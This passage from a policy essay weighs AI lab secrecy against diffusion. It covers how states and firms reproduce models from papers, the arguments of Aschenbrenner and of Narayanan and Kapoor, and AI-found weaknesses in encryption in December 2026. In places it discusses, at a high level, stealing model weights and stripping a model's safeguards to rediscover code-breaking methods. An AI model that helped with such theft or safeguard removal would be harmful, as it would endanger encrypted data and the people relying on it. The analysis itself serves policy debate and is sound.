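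A paper can be enough for a rich company to build the same system, because the company already has everything else it needs. ByteDance took two months to make up for what DeepSeek had left out. Mistakes in a paper also harm such a company the least, since it can afford to test the idea before relying on it.

A mid-sized state can train a respectable model, but published methods alone won't take it to the frontier. In May 2023, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon-40B. Training it took about a ninetieth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which had come out two months earlier, and it scored 22 points lower on the Capabilities Index. States can now start from much better open models. A state with a public supercomputer could manage the extra training that produced R1, which took about 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips. The resulting model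 could suit the state's own language or officials, but it would be about as capable as models anyone can already download.

North Korea is the hardest case to judge because so little is known about its researchers. A hundred smuggled chips would need about two months to do the same work as DeepSeek's 512, and a model of R1's size would hardly fit in their memory during training. They could easily handle a smaller model. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on the first version of the thousand-example s1K set took 26 minutes on 16 chips. North Korea could very probably do this, since the data and code are public and a competent programming team could do the work.

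Building a new large model from papers would be far harder for North Korea, even if it had the chips. Its researchers can't easily work at a leading laboratory, recruit people from one or ask a paper's authors for help, and Collins and Raff both found that such contact often decides whether a reproduction succeeds. The North Koreans who work remotely for companies under false identities are a partial exception. One who spent a year maintaining a company's training software would learn by doing and keep that skill after being caught. No publicly known case involves a worker in such a job.

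## Is secrecy worth its cost when so much is public?

Companies can't take back the methods they have published. They and their governments can still decide how closely to guard the rest, which includes finished models, unpublished methods and now dangerous discoveries that models help make. Some people want to guard all of it strictly. Others think it will spread anyway, so society should prepare. A middle group would guard the weights strictly but only some of the ideas.

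### The case for locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote to OpenAI's board after the 2023 intrusion, made the best-known case for secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series he published after leaving the company. He accepted that the older methods were public but worried about the newest ones, which the leading companies had stopped publishing. He expected these to lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He thought a few years' worth of these secrets could be as valuable as 10 to 100 times more computing power. That equals two to four years of research at the rate of progress he assumed, about 3.2-fold a year.

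He therefore thought that ideas needed protection immediately. Stolen weights would matter most later, once a model could do AI research itself, because a rival that stole it could start automating its own research right away. He also thought that protecting a lead would help with safety, because a country two years ahead could stop for a few months to fix a dangerous model, while a country only two months ahead would fall behind if it stopped.

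Aschenbrenner cites graphite as a historical example. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since some German scientists understood the problem of impurities and the army may have rejected pure graphite because of its cost. But the example shows how a secret can delay a rival for longer than rediscovery would take, if the rival makes a mistake and gives up.

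Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point about value at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said that people trying to steal them might be succeeding. He gave no example, but the figure is plausible. A trick that cuts the cost of training by 10% saves $100 million on a billion-dollar run, but very little for someone who can't afford a run that large.

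Aschenbrenner predicted that without much better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. No public case confirms this, though such a leak could easily stay hidden. The history of reasoning models, the kind of advance he had in mind, complicates his argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the central method before he wrote his essays, and a working recipe seven months after they appeared. If OpenAI is right that DeepSeek also trained on answers from OpenAI's models, part of the secret leaked through the product, and tighter laboratory security wouldn't have prevented that.

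His argument may be stronger for future discoveries, if they need as much computing to test as Barnett expects.

### The case for resilience

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that many organisations share their code, data and training methods, and that states and rich companies can afford the computing. They therefore oppose nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful models. It would need nearly every capable country to cooperate, and it would get harder to enforce as training became cheaper.

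They also think nonproliferation could make society more fragile. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, thousands of other organisations will depend on those models, and one flaw or break-in could affect them all. People who count on dangerous abilities staying scarce may also fail to prepare for their spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm happens. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but an email provider can scan links and block suspicious senders. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. These measures work whether attackers use an open model, a stolen one or no AI.

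Several people took up parts of this argument in December 2026. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. US agencies seem to agree that AI's new abilities will spread. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies expect these abilities to come into widespread use, including by cybercriminals and US adversaries, and want to strengthen the country's systems before then.

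Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that new technology takes a long time to change society, because organisations have to learn to use it safely. This delay gives defenders time. The argument probably applies less to an intelligence service than to a hospital, because the service doesn't need a regulator's approval and may not care much if the model's mistakes harm other people.

Their argument is mainly about public policy. It is a reason for governments not to depend on keeping models scarce, but it hardly justifies a company leaving its weights poorly guarded.

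### The case for guarding weights more strictly than ideas

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately take no position on which insights companies should share. They suggest considering whether an insight could enable harm, how likely others are to discover it, what competitors are doing, and how fast AI should develop overall. A technique that improves medical reasoning and one that makes weapons easier to build may call for different answers. They call the choice between spreading and controlling methods that improve AI in general "highly contested".

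They still accept that a company may guard its weights more strictly if it thinks thieves are more likely to want them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described policies of roughly this kind. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, but said it would share more research on safety, policy and standards. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, but wanted to share its safety research. Its stricter security rules, in force since May 2025, are mainly meant to make weights harder to steal.

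This compromise has practical advantages because guarding a file that few employees need to copy disrupts less work than stopping researchers from exchanging ideas, though the easiest things to guard aren't always the most valuable.

Choosing which ideas to guard is also hard. Google published the transformer before anyone knew how much it would matter. A company can call a method dangerous when it mostly wants to keep competitors from using it. OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for saying little about GPT-4, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

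### Testing the argument from diffusion

People who doubt the value of secrecy often rely on an argument that, spelled out, goes like this:

1. Most of the techniques behind leading models are public.
2. Others will soon discover or learn the rest.
3. It isn't worth paying much to guard something that others will soon have.
4. Companies and governments should therefore put their effort into resilience rather than secrecy.

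The first premise is well supported for the main techniques, but much less so for data mixtures, training environments and failed experiments. It also has little bearing on the newest methods. A company that uses mostly published techniques can still owe its whole lead to one it hasn't published.

Some good evidence supports the second premise, including the four months between o1 and R1 and the short lag between open and closed models. But an open developer took more than a year to match GPT-4. Even if everything about how to train a model were public, its weights wouldn't be, and someone would still have to pay for the training.

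How much theft adds to the spread of a secret depends on how many others are close to the same discovery. The table compares a crowded field with a nearly empty one, assuming that spies have a 20% chance of stealing a company's secret within a year. It uses made-up probabilities and treats all the discoveries and the theft as independent of one another.

| Rivals working on the problem | Chance that a rival has the secret within a year | The same chance if theft is impossible |
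|---|---|---|
| Five, each with a 20% chance of discovering it | 74% | 67% |
| Two, each with a 5% chance of discovering it | 28% | 10% |

Perfect security lowers the risk by only seven percentage points in the crowded field, but by 18 points, or almost two-thirds, in the nearly empty one. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the crowded field in mind and Aschenbrenner the nearly empty one, so both views could be right about different secrets.

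The third premise fails when a short delay is valuable. Six months may be worth little to a company whose customers barely notice the difference between two models, but they are worth a lot if engineers can use the time to repair a flaw. The delay could also matter more if AI speeds up research, as Aschenbrenner expects.

The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. A government can help companies guard dangerous discoveries and also prepare for their spread, and secrecy can give it time to prepare.

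The evidence for diffusion still limits the case for secrecy, because even a well-guarded method gives a company an advantage only until someone else finds it or something better. For most efficiency gains, the formula for time saved gives months to a few years, so expensive restrictions have to be worth it within that period.

### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't check what companies don't show them. To test whether a training method makes models deceptive, a safety researcher needs to know the method and often needs the model too. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Each evaluator would be one more person for a spy to approach, but the added risk seems small. If 2,000 employees know a company's main secrets, as Dean's forecast assumes, 20 evaluators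 would increase the number of people who know them by 1%.

Aschenbrenner's own case shows how security rules can interfere with safety work. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking. He says he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI has said it disagrees with many of his later claims about the company. Even if he misjudged what was sensitive, researchers who hear of the case may decide it is safer not to ask outsiders for advice.

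Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from their second level upwards. At their fourth level, a company would also review what employees publish and post on social media. Without an independent person to complain to, employees might reasonably doubt that the reviewers would remove only technical secrets.

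Many researchers want to publish because that is how other scientists learn what they have done. Apple began letting its AI researchers publish in 2016, after critics had said for years that its secrecy made them hard to recruit. When Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, a former researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is a career killer. High pay makes up for some of this, and OpenAI and Anthropic still attract excellent people while publishing little about their best models. Stricter rules on travel, nationality and remote work would make recruiting harder than limits on publishing do.

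Most of these drawbacks come from hiding methods rather than guarding weights. A company can keep its weights secure and still publish its safety tests, let evaluators use the model under supervision and allow employees to talk about risks.

### When does publication help attackers more?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to decide such cases in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publication helps attackers only if they would not otherwise have the knowledge and can use it. The same is true of defenders, but they also need a solution to be possible, someone to work on finding it, and everyone at risk to adopt it.

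Computer security researchers have long published software flaws, usually after giving the software's maker time to repair them. This often helps defenders more than attackers, because one company can write a patch and send it to millions of customers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that the same reasoning may not apply to AI. If a paper explains how to produce convincing fake videos, for instance, no patch can stop people from believing them.

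A method for training models more cheaply helps almost everyone who can use it, including defenders. The main harm of publishing it is that the company loses its lead, unless the method also gives dangerous abilities to people who couldn't afford them before. Publishing the weights of a model like Claude Mythos Preview is more dangerous, because attackers can exploit the flaws it finds at once, while defenders still have to repair them.

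A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is harder to judge than either. A solution may already exist, but adopting it can mean changing nearly every computer on the internet.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a common method, is secure only if it is hard to find the two large prime numbers multiplied to make a key. Another common method uses elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break both, so governments and companies had already begun moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses different mathematics.

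On 2 December 2026, the NSA called on operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" this move. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In a joint statement, the NSA and other US officials played down the immediate risk. Both positions can be true, because a weakness that nobody can exploit on a large scale today is still urgent if replacing the affected systems takes years.

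The NSA didn't identify the companies or the weak algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards and that they had restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

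Many people confused these findings with some that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the regular grids of points behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had found a theoretical attack for a quantum computer, but at the key sizes used in practice it was much slower than attacks already known. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

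### How could an adversary get the method?

World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language summary of the Financial Times report on security at Anthropic and OpenAI, attributes to the NSA a more specific warning that an adversary who stole the discoveries, or made them through its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that any code-breaking method AI companies discover may be vulnerable to theft. The description of a mathematical attack might fill a few dozen pages, so limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop someone from stealing it. A thief could also take the weights of the model that helped find the weakness and ask it to look for the weakness again, so protecting the method requires protecting the model too. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards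 so that their models won't help develop such attacks, but someone with the weights could remove them.

Better security can't stop independent research. Two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that the field is at least somewhat crowded, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones. The companies point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones. If code-breaking ability follows the usual lag between models, other developers could have a comparable model within about a year. They would still have to apply it to code-breaking and might need skilled cryptographers to guide it.

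The warning also gives adversaries a reason to look for weaknesses, because they now know that some exist and that current models can help find them. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to remove several cryptographic methods, including some that protect websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies. It doesn't say that anyone has broken these methods, and none of them had been approved for national security systems. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. An adversary could guess where to look from what defenders replace first. The government could hardly avoid this, because people can't replace a system without being told which one.

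### What the delay is worth

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Other deadlines are much later. The table shows how long systems would stay vulnerable if an adversary obtained a practical method at the start of 2028 or 2030, assuming that organisations finish at the end of their deadline year.

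| Systems | Deadline | Vulnerable if the method gets out in January 2028 | Vulnerable if it gets out in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | Mid-2027 | Not at all | Not at all |
| Organisations that follow Google's recommendation | 2029 | 2 years | Not at all |
| Important US government systems, for exchanging keys | 2030 | 3 years | 1 year |
| Important US government systems, for digital signatures | 2031 | 4 years | 2 years |
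| Other US government systems | 2035 | 8 years | 6 years |

The government's deadlines come from an order that President Trump signed in June 2026, before the December warning, so officials may bring them forward. Two more years of secrecy would help nearly everyone in the table, but only because they are using the time to replace their systems.

Secrecy works better for signatures than for confidential messages. A forged signature is useful only while computers still accept the old method, so a company that switches in time is safe. Confidential messages don't have this protection, because adversaries may already have stored copies to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for this problem with quantum computers in mind, and it works equally well here. Data is safe only if

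migration time + time the data must stay secret < time until an adversary can decrypt it

Suppose a company needs six months to switch systems and sends medical records that must stay private for ten years. The last records sent under the old system would be protected only if no adversary had the method for ten and a half years. Expecting that seems very optimistic, given how quickly two companies found such weaknesses. Switching faster protects future messages, but not those someone has already copied.

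### How much should the companies have told?

The companies' silence also caused problems. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately shared its lattice findings with several cryptographers in November, and that rumours spread for about ten days. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly withholding such discoveries. After Anthropic published the papers, Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy "shameful" and blamed them for unnecessary panic. He has a point about the lattice papers, since the attack threatened nobody in practice, but Anthropic and the outside cryptographers needed some time to establish that.

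The panic didn't end with publication. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrency prices plunged as investors tried to make sense of the official warnings. A US official told people they didn't need to hoard food. The companies and the government explained only on 5 December that there were two sets of findings and that the secret ones didn't affect the post-quantum standards. Explaining this on 2 December would probably have helped, and an attacker would have learned very little from it.

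Goldwasser would accept delays in disclosing discoveries but not a slowdown in making them, since slowing legitimate research doesn't stop adversaries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in people trusting cryptography, but her view is common in her field. Cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed, and a failed attack that stays secret can't add to that trust.

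The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's papers, asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they had spent. This is a good example of selective secrecy. Three of Anthropic's four lattice papers increased confidence in one family of methods, and publishing such results helps defenders choose a replacement for current systems. Until that replacement is in place, publishing the current systems' weaknesses would mostly help attackers.

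That could take a very long time for some equipment. Sabin notes that certain devices have encryption built in for their whole working life, so changing it means replacing the hardware. The NSA advises isolating and monitoring systems that operators can't fix immediately, which would limit the damage even if an adversary already had the method.
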